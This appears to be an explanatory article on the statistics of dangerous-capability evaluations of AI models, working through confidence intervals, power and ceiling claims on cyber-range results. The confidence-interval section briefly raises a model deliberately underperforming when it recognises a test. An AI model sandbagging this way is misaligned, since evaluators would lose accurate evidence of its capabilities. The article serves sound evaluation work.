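# How much a few very hard tasks can show about whether an AI model has reached the top level of a capability test

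## What it means to say a model has reached the hardest level

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help people cause serious harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on new models, often with tasks in levels of increasing difficulty, and the companies have tied their precautions to the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A threshold in such a framework marks the point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

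Much therefore depends on the hardest level, which also has the least evidence because it usually contains only a handful of tasks. "The model has reached the top level" can mean at least three things, and the same results may support them to very different degrees.

### Tasks, attempts and levels

A task is a problem with a fixed starting point and a check for success. In many cyber tasks the check is a "flag", a string of characters that the model can read only after breaking into a system. An attempt is one independent run of the model on one task, and it either succeeds or fails. A language model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. A task's success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, given a fixed model, set of tools and budget.

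That last condition matters a lot. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. With a better scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions), the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each. Both figures can be correct because they come from different set-ups.

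People usually assign a task's level by how hard they expect it to be for humans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, reports that models succeed on "apprentice-level" cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Human difficulty is an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Two tasks at the same level may therefore differ widely in difficulty for the model being tested.

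The hardest level is usually the smallest because its tasks take the most work to write, check and run. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 50 cyber challenges that Google developed with a third party, 12 of them at the hard level. A newer and harder set, in which each challenge simulates a whole attack in several stages, had 13. To test skill at machine-learning research, Google used five tasks from a public collection of seven, leaving out two that need internet access. It used 24 runs of each task, with a limit of two hours per run, for a total of up to 240 hours.

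From here on, the arithmetic uses an invented test with 60 tasks at level one, 40 at level two, 20 at level three and 5 at level four. The model makes 6 attempts at each task. That makes 750 attempts, of which 30, or 4%, are at level four.

### Three things that "it can do level four" may mean

Suppose the model attempts each of the five hardest tasks, A to E, six times. It solves A, B and C every time, D once and E never. That makes 19 successes in 30 attempts, or 63%. Suppose also that the evaluators had decided beforehand that 50% would count as being able to do level four.

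The claim may concern the success probability on one named task. If p on task A were only 50%, six successes in a row would happen with probability 0.5 to the sixth power, which is 1.6%. So the model very probably clears the bar on A. By the same sum it very probably falls short on E. (This assumes that somebody named the task before seeing the results. Whoever picks the best of five afterwards has given luck five chances.)

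If the claim is instead about the average success probability over these five tasks, that average is above the threshold. The observed figure is 63%, and only D gave mixed results, so another 30 attempts at the same tasks would probably give a similar average.

The claim may instead be about the level average, meaning the average over all the tasks that could have been put at level four. The results are weak evidence about that average, because the evaluators might easily have written a different five tasks. The model can do three of the current tasks and can barely do the other two. Suppose the evaluators later add 15 tasks of the same kind and the model reliably solves five of them. It now solves 8 of 20, or 40%, and falls below the bar, although its results on tasks A to E haven't changed.

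From one set of results, the answer is yes for task A, no for task E and yes for the five tasks together, but there is no verdict for the level. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between the two averages in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of items and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. In the comparison that NIST published, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

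Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts at a fixed set of tasks can make the estimate for those tasks as precise as one likes, but even knowing the success probability p on those tasks exactly leaves uncertainty about the tasks nobody tried. The average for a level can also hide differences between tasks. In their example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks in a population and 0.8 on the rest, so its average is 0.35, although that is not its success probability on any single task.

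Real tasks often vary widely in difficulty for a given model, with many solved in every run or in none. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in some runs but not others. The pattern also held for a much stronger model on easier work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer-use tasks five times, and earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and in none on six. But the pattern is not universal. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in scores on four research tasks to noise between runs of the same configuration. A model close to reaching the hardest level is by definition working near the limit of its ability, so one might expect it to solve more of its hard tasks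 in only some runs than the coding and computer-use results suggest.

Which of the three quantities matters depends on the decision. A single task can be enough if it closely copies the feared attack. Success on it is solid evidence and sets what Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on what the model can do. For most decisions about safeguards, the level average seems closest to what people want to know, because attackers will not confine themselves to tasks A to E. It is also the hardest to estimate, because "all the tasks that could have been put at level four" is a vague population, and evaluators write the tasks they know how to write rather than drawing at random. Milletarì and Kundu treat tasks as independent draws from a common population, but they call this a modelling assumption and note that no number of attempts corrects an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

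### Crossing, and the two ways to get it wrong

A model has reached the hardest level when its true performance on that level is at or above a threshold set in advance. For the invented test, suppose the threshold is an average of 50% across the level. True performance means the model's underlying probability of success, which nobody observes, rather than the 63% it scored. The threshold is set in advance because evaluators who chose it after seeing the score could reach either verdict.

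Published thresholds are looser than this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one way to reach the company's "Critical" level, in which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition doesn't specify how many systems the model must exploit or how often it must succeed. Experts have to judge whether a given number of solved tasks meets a definition like this.

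A false crossing is a declaration that a model has crossed when it has not, and a missed crossing is a failure to declare a crossing that has happened. A ceiling claim, the statement that the model has not crossed, is wrong exactly when the model has crossed. Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro contains both a declared crossing and a ceiling claim. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, which took it over an "alert threshold", a warning line that Google sets below the capability level it fears. It solved none of the 13 newer challenges from end to end, and Google took this to "confirm" that the model was still below the feared level. "Confirm" is a strong word for 13 tasks and results that Google itself called preliminary. The score of zero is stronger evidence about those 13 challenges with that scaffold than about other attacks of similar difficulty.

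Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a crossing of a given size when one exists. The size must be stated because a model with a level average of 95% is far easier to detect than one at 55%. A simplified version of the invented test shows how power and the two errors are related. In this version, the model either always or never solves a given task, so its level average is the share of possible tasks it can solve. The five tasks are drawn at random, and the evaluators declare a crossing if the model solves at least a chosen number of them.

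| Tasks solved before evaluators declare a crossing | Chance of a false crossing if the level average is 40% | Chance of a missed crossing if the level average is 60% | Power at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 66% | 9% | 91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 9% | 66% | 34% |

With five tasks, the evaluators can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Running a hundred attempts per task instead of six would not change any number in the table.

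*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends calculating statistical power before choosing the number of runs. In the 60,000 runs at software-repair tasks it draws on, a model's score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. At level four of the invented test, changing one task's result between pass and fail moves the score by 20 points.

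### What a confidence interval does and does not say

Evaluators who report uncertainty usually give a confidence interval, which is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, most often 95%. If a thousand institutes each ran the same test on the same model and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value, but no institute could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them.

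The 95% is thus a property of the method. Saying that one particular interval, such as 35% to 85%, has a 95% chance of containing the true value requires a further assumption about how plausible the various values were before the test. If an interval includes the 50% threshold, the data are consistent both with the model having crossed it and with the model not having crossed it.

What a confidence interval describes also depends on what counts as a repetition. If all thousand institutes use tasks A to E, their intervals are for the average on those five tasks. If each institute writes five tasks of its own, the intervals have to be for the average across the whole level, and they will normally be a good deal wider because they must allow for chance in which tasks get written. It is easy to report the narrower interval with a claim about the whole level by mistake, and the error is hard to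 spot.

No interval of this sort accounts for errors caused by a poor scaffold, unrepresentative tasks, or a model that deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test, a possibility that Barnett and Thiergart discuss. Some formulas also fail for small counts. After no successes in six attempts, the simplest one gives an interval of zero width, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that a lack of successes does not prove that p is zero.

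### What each error costs

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If testers fail to notice that a model has reached one of these levels, the developer therefore releases it without the security and deployment measures that the framework reserves for such models. The mistake may stay hidden until somebody exploits it, and if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) have leaked or been made public, nobody can recall them. Wrongly concluding that a model has reached a level is easier to correct, because the developer can lift the restrictions after more testing.

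Treating a model as having reached the hardest level has drawbacks, though. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Restrictions may also hurt defenders. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno for CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues against over-restricting models with cyber skills because defenders should be able to deploy them before attackers do. Musheno also points out that an impressive skill is not automatically dangerous, so even a model that has reached the level may not need the full set of restrictions.

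If missing a crossing is ten times as harmful as declaring a false one, evaluators should declare a crossing whenever the probability that one has happened exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the simplified test, suppose the level average is either 40% or 60%, with even odds beforehand. If the model solves none of the five tasks, the probability that its average is 60% falls only to about 12%, so the evaluators should still declare a crossing. This crude example favours that result by leaving out lower averages, which a score of zero would support. But it shows how little five tasks can do to separate a model somewhat below the threshold from one somewhat above it.

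Google labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (its critical capability level) when the evidence does not exclude that level, and applies mitigations accordingly. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule and used nearly the same words about Astra. Neither company's document specifies a probability for "rule out". A test with a handful of hard tasks could not establish with certainty that a model is below the level, so in practice somebody has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

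## What ten attempts at one hard task can show

The simplest case to analyse is a single task that a model attempts several times. With only one task, there is no variation between tasks, and we only need to estimate p, the model's probability of success on that task. Some of the most closely watched results of 2026 have this form, because the hardest cyber tests are now single, very long tasks.

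### The results and the binomial model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to break into. In The Last Ones, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single task with independent runs. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

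Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to solve The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. The post doesn't give the number of attempts on that range, so the "0 of 10" used below assumes ten, as on The Last Ones.

AISI then tested a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A NIST evaluation recorded 1 success in 10 attempts on the same range for Kimi K3, a model with publicly available weights.

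AISI's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The standard model for counts like these is the binomial distribution. If each of n attempts succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of exactly k successes is

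C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. With p = 30%, a model scores exactly 3 out of 10 about 27% of the time. But a model with p = 50% also gets that score 12% of the time, and one with p = 10% gets it 6% of the time. So a score of 3 out of 10 fits a wide range of abilities.

Both assumptions can fail. If runs share a fault, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the count won't show it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes such a fault on Zero Energy, a router misconfiguration that let models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines, a step AISI had intended to require. Twelve successes out of twelve are therefore strong evidence about the range as it was set up, but weaker evidence about the range AISI meant to build.

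Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable if the interruption had nothing to do with how the attack was going. Counting it as a failure would change the result from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12 and lower the bottom of the 95% interval from 72% to 62%.

### Three intervals for the same count

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the "exact" interval, is calculated directly from the binomial formula. For 3 successes in 10, its lower end is 6.7%, the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is 65.2%, the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The method is guaranteed to capture the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. Because successes come in whole numbers, it usually captures p more often than that, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

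The Wilson interval uses an approximation. It contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is calculated separately for each p. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 11% to 60%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, in which all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After k successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, its mean is 4/12, or 33%, and its middle 95% runs from 11% to 61%. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of being in that range.

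The table applies all three to the published counts. The last column shows the usual textbook formula, which goes badly wrong in some rows.

| Result | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Usual normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (first Mythos checkpoint, Cooling Tower, assumed count) | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3, The Last Ones) | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% | −9% to 29% |
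| 3 of 10 (first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5, The Last Ones; newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower) | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos checkpoint, The Last Ones) | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The intervals from the three sound methods differ by a few percentage points, which matters much less than how wide they all are. If evaluators had set a threshold of 50% on The Last Ones, neither 3 nor 6 successes in 10 attempts would show whether a model had crossed it. A model with p = 50% scores 8 or more out of 10 about 5.5% of the time, so at the 5% level it takes at least 9 successes to show that p is above 50%. By symmetry, it takes at most 1 success to show that p is below 50%. Scores from 2 to 8 are inconclusive. Even a model with p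 = 80% would score 9 or 10 only 38% of the time, so ten attempts would usually fail to show that it had crossed the threshold.

Kimi K3's single success shows that p is above zero, which is all NIST needs to say that the model is capable of completing the range. Only one success in ten attempts is also good evidence that p is below 50%. A reader who sees only one of these conclusions will get a misleading impression.

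With only ten attempts, the choice of prior noticeably changes the Bayesian interval. Suppose evaluators expected a model to probably fail and used a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, whose mean is 10%. After 3 successes in 10, their interval would be 6% to 40%, instead of the 11% to 61% they would get from a uniform prior. Experts' expectations can also be badly wrong. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With the same pessimistic prior, twelve successes out of twelve would give an average estimate of only 59%, against 93% with the uniform prior. A pessimistic prior can therefore delay evaluators in recognizing that a model has reached the top level, so they should always report the prior with a Bayesian result, and preferably the result under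 a second prior too.

### Why the usual formula fails

The formula most people learn for a 95% confidence interval after n attempts is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The approximation improves as the number of results grows, and ten is a small number. The formula also uses the observed rate to estimate how much the results vary. After ten failures the observed rate is zero, so the estimated variation is also zero, and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

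With ten attempts, the interval also fails for scores close to 0 and 10. It extends below 0% for scores of 1 and 2 and above 100% for scores of 8 and 9, so only scores from 3 to 7 produce a range of possible success rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true probability. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it at close to the stated rate at every size.

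The coverage for ten attempts can be calculated exactly. If the true success rate p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the eleven possible scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely, and the usual formula's 95% interval contains p only about 77% of the time. Almost all of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 10, which make up 2 of the 11 cases (18%), because the formula then gives a zero-width interval that always misses p.

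The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the observed results, does not help because resampling ten failures always produces ten failures. Bowyer and colleagues also found that some models' error bars shrank to nothing or extended beyond the possible range on two real tests, a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious. Their advice is sensible for most benchmarks, but there is a case for Clopper-Pearson when testing for a dangerous capability. Their main simulation averages over all values of p, and an interval that performs well on average can do worse at particular values. If p is 1.7%, the Wilson interval for ten attempts contains it only 84% of the time, because a single success raises the lower end to 1.8%, just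 above p. A developer who wants to make a guarantee might reasonably accept Clopper-Pearson's slightly wider interval because it contains p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is.

### Comparing two models on one task

The newer Mythos checkpoint solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first. AISI treats this as an example of how a later version of the same model can be notably more capable. How much of that conclusion can the two counts support?

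Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the checkpoints are equally good, so that their 9 successes would be spread at random over the 20 attempts. A split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would then occur 37% of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and by convention researchers usually want it to be below 5%. The results on Cooling Tower, taken as 0 of 10 and 3 of 10, give a p-value of 21%.

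In the Cooling Tower comparison, Fisher's test takes into account the uncertainty in both checkpoints' success rates. A simpler calculation treats the newer checkpoint's observed rate of 30% as known, although its interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the first checkpoint had that same 30% success probability, it would fail ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time.

The results on the two ranges support each other. A version of the test that combines the evidence from both ranges while keeping them separate gives a p-value of about 7%. This is suggestive, but it falls short of the usual 5% threshold and depends on the assumed ten attempts. AISI also records how many steps a model completes in each run, which can reveal differences that the counts of full solutions don't show.

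A p-value of 37% doesn't mean there is a 37% probability that the checkpoints are the same, nor does it show that they are. With uniform priors, the Bayesian calculation gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better on The Last Ones, but this figure and the p-value measure different things. Fisher's test is also biased towards finding no difference in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues cite an old result that it matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, in which one model starts out perfect and the other hopeless.

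An interval for the size of the difference is more useful than either number. Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Ten attempts per model were unlikely to show whether the two models differed. If their true success probabilities were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. If one model scored 3 out of 10, the other would have to score at least 9 for the difference to be statistically significant. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60% requires about 42 attempts per model. With Fisher's test, which is more conservative, it requires closer to 50.

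A handful of runs can still show that one model nearly always succeeds where another nearly always fails. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, the p-value would be about 1%. It is harder to detect a change from sometimes succeeding to succeeding somewhat more often, and a model close to a threshold is likely to show that kind of change.

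### What ten failures leave open

Zero successes deserve separate treatment because they are the usual basis for a ceiling claim. The calculation is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with the result. The largest value that remains is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

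For n = 10 this is 25.9%, so a model that solves the task about one time in four would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

The 26% here is lower than the 31% from the Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while this calculation allows the whole 5% at the upper end. A one-sided bound like this one makes sense when the question is only how high p might be, but comparing published figures requires knowing which kind of bound each one uses.

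For larger n, the upper bound after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Failures in a row, no successes | Exact 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
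| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic for five attempts but good enough from about twenty. It also shows that the bound falls slowly, since halving it takes twice as many attempts.

Whether 26% is reassuring depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If p is at the bound, an attacker succeeds at least once 59% of the time with three attempts and 95% of the time with ten. The second figure is 95% because the bound is the value of p at which all ten attempts fail 5% of the time. The same holds for any n, so n failures in n attempts can never rule out, at the 95% level, that somebody else with n attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators who want to draw useful conclusions about a persistent attacker therefore have to make many more attempts than they expect the attacker to make.

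That is a worst case. With a uniform prior, the best guess after ten failures is a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next attempt succeeds, and a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten does. Repeated attempts may also be riskier for a real attacker than for an evaluator, because a failed intrusion can alert defenders, whereas AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms. But an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hacked can spread the attempts over many victims.

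More attempts may be affordable. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 59 attempts needed to bring the bound below 5% would cost about $9,900, and the 299 needed to bring it below 1% about $50,000. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 per solution, 299 attempts would cost about $128,000. But these figures are for models that succeed, and a model that keeps failing may use its entire budget on every run. They also leave out staff time and the cost of running the simulated network.

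The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because of unfamiliar behaviour it saw in the models. Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might raise p. Why the runs fail also matters. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. In that case, a bound on the chance of completing the whole range is weak evidence of the skill the range was built to test.

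### A test for absence

An upper bound leaves the reader to judge whether it is low enough. The alternative is to choose a threshold in advance and test whether p is below it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided hypothesis test to determine when k successes in n independent trials justify concluding that the true rate is below a safety threshold p₀. They derive exact tests for small samples, power curves, and a sequential version that can stop early.

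To test for absence, we assume that the capability is present at p₀ or above and reject that assumption only if the data contradict it. This reverses the ordinary significance test, which starts from the assumption that there is nothing to find, so a small test that finds nothing seems to confirm it. With the assumption reversed, a small test fails to rule the capability out, which is the better default when missing a crossing would be serious.

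In the standard binomial version, suppose p₀ is 30% and the model makes ten attempts. If p were exactly 30%, ten failures would happen 2.8% of the time, and one success or none would happen 14.9% of the time. At the 5% level, evaluators can therefore conclude that p is below 30% only if the model never succeeds. If p₀ is 50%, they can conclude that p is below it even after one success. If p₀ is 10%, a model exactly at the threshold would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so no result from ten attempts could show that p is below 10%. Evaluators would need at least 29 attempts, and if they ran only 29, the model would have to fail them all.

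A power curve shows how often a test rejects its starting assumption at each true value of p. Because that assumption is reversed here, power is the chance of correctly clearing a model that is below the threshold. The table gives points on three such curves.

| True p | 10 attempts, threshold 50%, clear with at most 1 success | 10 attempts, threshold 30%, clear with no success | 100 attempts, threshold 10%, clear with at most 4 successes |
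|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 90% | over 99% |
| 5% | 91% | 60% | 44% |
| 10% | 74% | 35% | 2% (an error) |
| 20% | 38% | 11% | under 0.1% (an error) |

The middle column shows the drawback of requiring a perfect record. A model with p = 10% is well below the 30% threshold, yet ten attempts would fail to clear it about two times in three. Developers could therefore face restrictions on a model that doesn't warrant them because the test was too small. More attempts make it harder to clear a model above the threshold and easier to clear one well below it.

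Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Published claims often don't state a threshold, so somebody has to infer one, and whether a test counts as underpowered can depend on that inference. The general finding is still easy to believe because of the arithmetic. Ten failures can support the claim that the model succeeds less than 30% of the time. But the claim that it cannot do the task at all implies a threshold near zero, and no feasible number of failures would be enough to support that.

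Testing several capabilities at once requires a stricter standard for each. If evaluators test five capabilities at the 5% level and every one is right at its threshold, they have a 23% chance of wrongly clearing at least one when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the five must meet a 1% level. Ten failures on each capability then support an upper bound of only 37% instead of 26%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover this correction and the Simes correction, a less strict procedure that considers the ranked p-values together.

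### How far a clean record should move belief

A bound or a test can show what a clean record rules out, but a decision-maker may also want to know how much that record should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. The same mathematics applies to attempts at a hard task, with a solved task in place of a harmful output.

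Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the rate is elevated and one in which it is acceptable, often half as high. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result under the elevated rate divided by its chance under the acceptable one. After n failures with no success it is

((1 − elevated rate)/(1 − acceptable rate))^n.

Evaluators multiply the earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is near 1, they have learned almost nothing from the clean record, because it was about equally likely whether or not the model had reached the top level.

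The first two rows of the table below apply Kaur's formula to the higher success rates that matter on a cyber range. The last column gives the number of consecutive failures that would cut the odds tenfold. A tenfold cut is needed when a missed crossing is ten times as harmful as a false one and the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

| Elevated rate against acceptable rate | Factor by which ten failures cut the odds | Failures needed to cut the odds tenfold |
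|---|---|---|
| 30% against 15% | 7.0 | 12 |
| 10% against 5% | 1.7 | 43 |
| 1% against 0.5% | 1.05 | 458 |

Ten failures are decent evidence against a success rate of 30%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%. Someone who started at even odds on the 1% rate would still give it a probability of about 49% after seeing them.

Kaur proves that, for a given maximum number of trials, there is a boundary success rate above which a clean record can shift the odds by a required factor and below which none can, however varied the tests are. For halving the odds with 100,000 trials, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. With ten attempts it is about 13%, so if the feared success rate is lower than that, ten failures cannot even halve the odds that the model has it.

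A model can also produce a clean record by luck. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, a model that responds harmfully once in a thousand times would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts. Similarly, a model with a 5% chance of solving a cyber range on each attempt would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time.

Kaur does not conclude that clean records are worthless. When the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model at 1% would produce about five harmful outputs on average. But a clean record of any length is almost no evidence about whether a model can do something at all, which one reproduced success nearly settles.

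The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. The rates are assumed, not measured, and the results depend on which two are compared. Ten failures cut the odds of a 30% success rate by a factor of 32 when the alternative is 1%, but only by a factor of 7 when it is 15%. Anyone who reports such a figure should therefore explain why those two rates are the relevant ones.

The count must also include only independent attempts. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A run on a cyber range is likewise one attempt, even though GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Trying hundreds of approaches within a run makes that run more likely to succeed, but it doesn't increase n.

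Kaur also argues that a clean record is hard to interpret without a positive control, a model known to have the capability, which shows how often the test detects it. Before any model had solved Zero Energy, a failure might have meant that the model was too weak, that its tools were inadequate or that the range was impossible. The Astra results make the last explanation very unlikely and show how often a capable model succeeds. Going by the lower end of the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra, an equally capable model would solve the range at least 74% of the time and fail three times in a row less than 2% of the time. A few failures by another model with the same starting position and tools would then be good evidence that it is less capable than Astra at this task, though it might still succeed 10% or 20% of the time.

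## More tasks or more attempts

Judging a model on a whole level requires an average over several tasks, so evaluators with a limited budget must choose between more tasks and more attempts at each. Thirty runs could cover 30 tasks once each or five tasks six times each. Neither design biases the score up or down, but the 30 tasks usually give a much more precise estimate of the level average.

### Where the error in an average score comes from

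Suppose evaluators draw M tasks at random from all those that could belong to the level, and the model makes n independent attempts at each. The model's success probability, p, differs from task to task. The mean of p across all possible tasks, μ, is the level average that the evaluators want to know. The task-to-task variance, τ², is the average squared distance between a task's p and μ. The model's score is the average of its success rates on the M tasks.

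Milletarì and Kundu work out how much this score would vary if somebody repeated the test with new tasks and new attempts. They first hold the tasks fixed. If the model has probability p of solving a task, its observed success rate over n attempts then varies only by luck, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Averaging over M tasks divides the average variance by M, so luck in the attempts adds the average of p(1 − p), divided by n × M, to the variance of the score.

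Now suppose the evaluators somehow knew p exactly for every task they drew. Their average would still miss μ, because they might have drawn easier or harder tasks. An average of M independent draws, each with variance τ², has variance τ²/M. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, the two contributions add up:

variance of the score = (τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M.

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the level average.

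Raising n reduces only the attempt noise. If a task is unusually easy for its level, it is easy on every attempt, so the extra attempts all share the same error. A new task adds a new draw of difficulty as well as a new attempt, which is why M divides both the difficulty term and the attempt term.

With one attempt per task, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/M, regardless of how difficulty varies across tasks. This is because the average of p(1 − p) equals μ minus the average of p², τ² equals the average of p² minus μ², and the two add up to μ(1 − μ). For a fixed number of runs, using a different task for each run therefore gives at least as low a variance as any other design. Repeating tasks does equally well only if p is the same for all of them.

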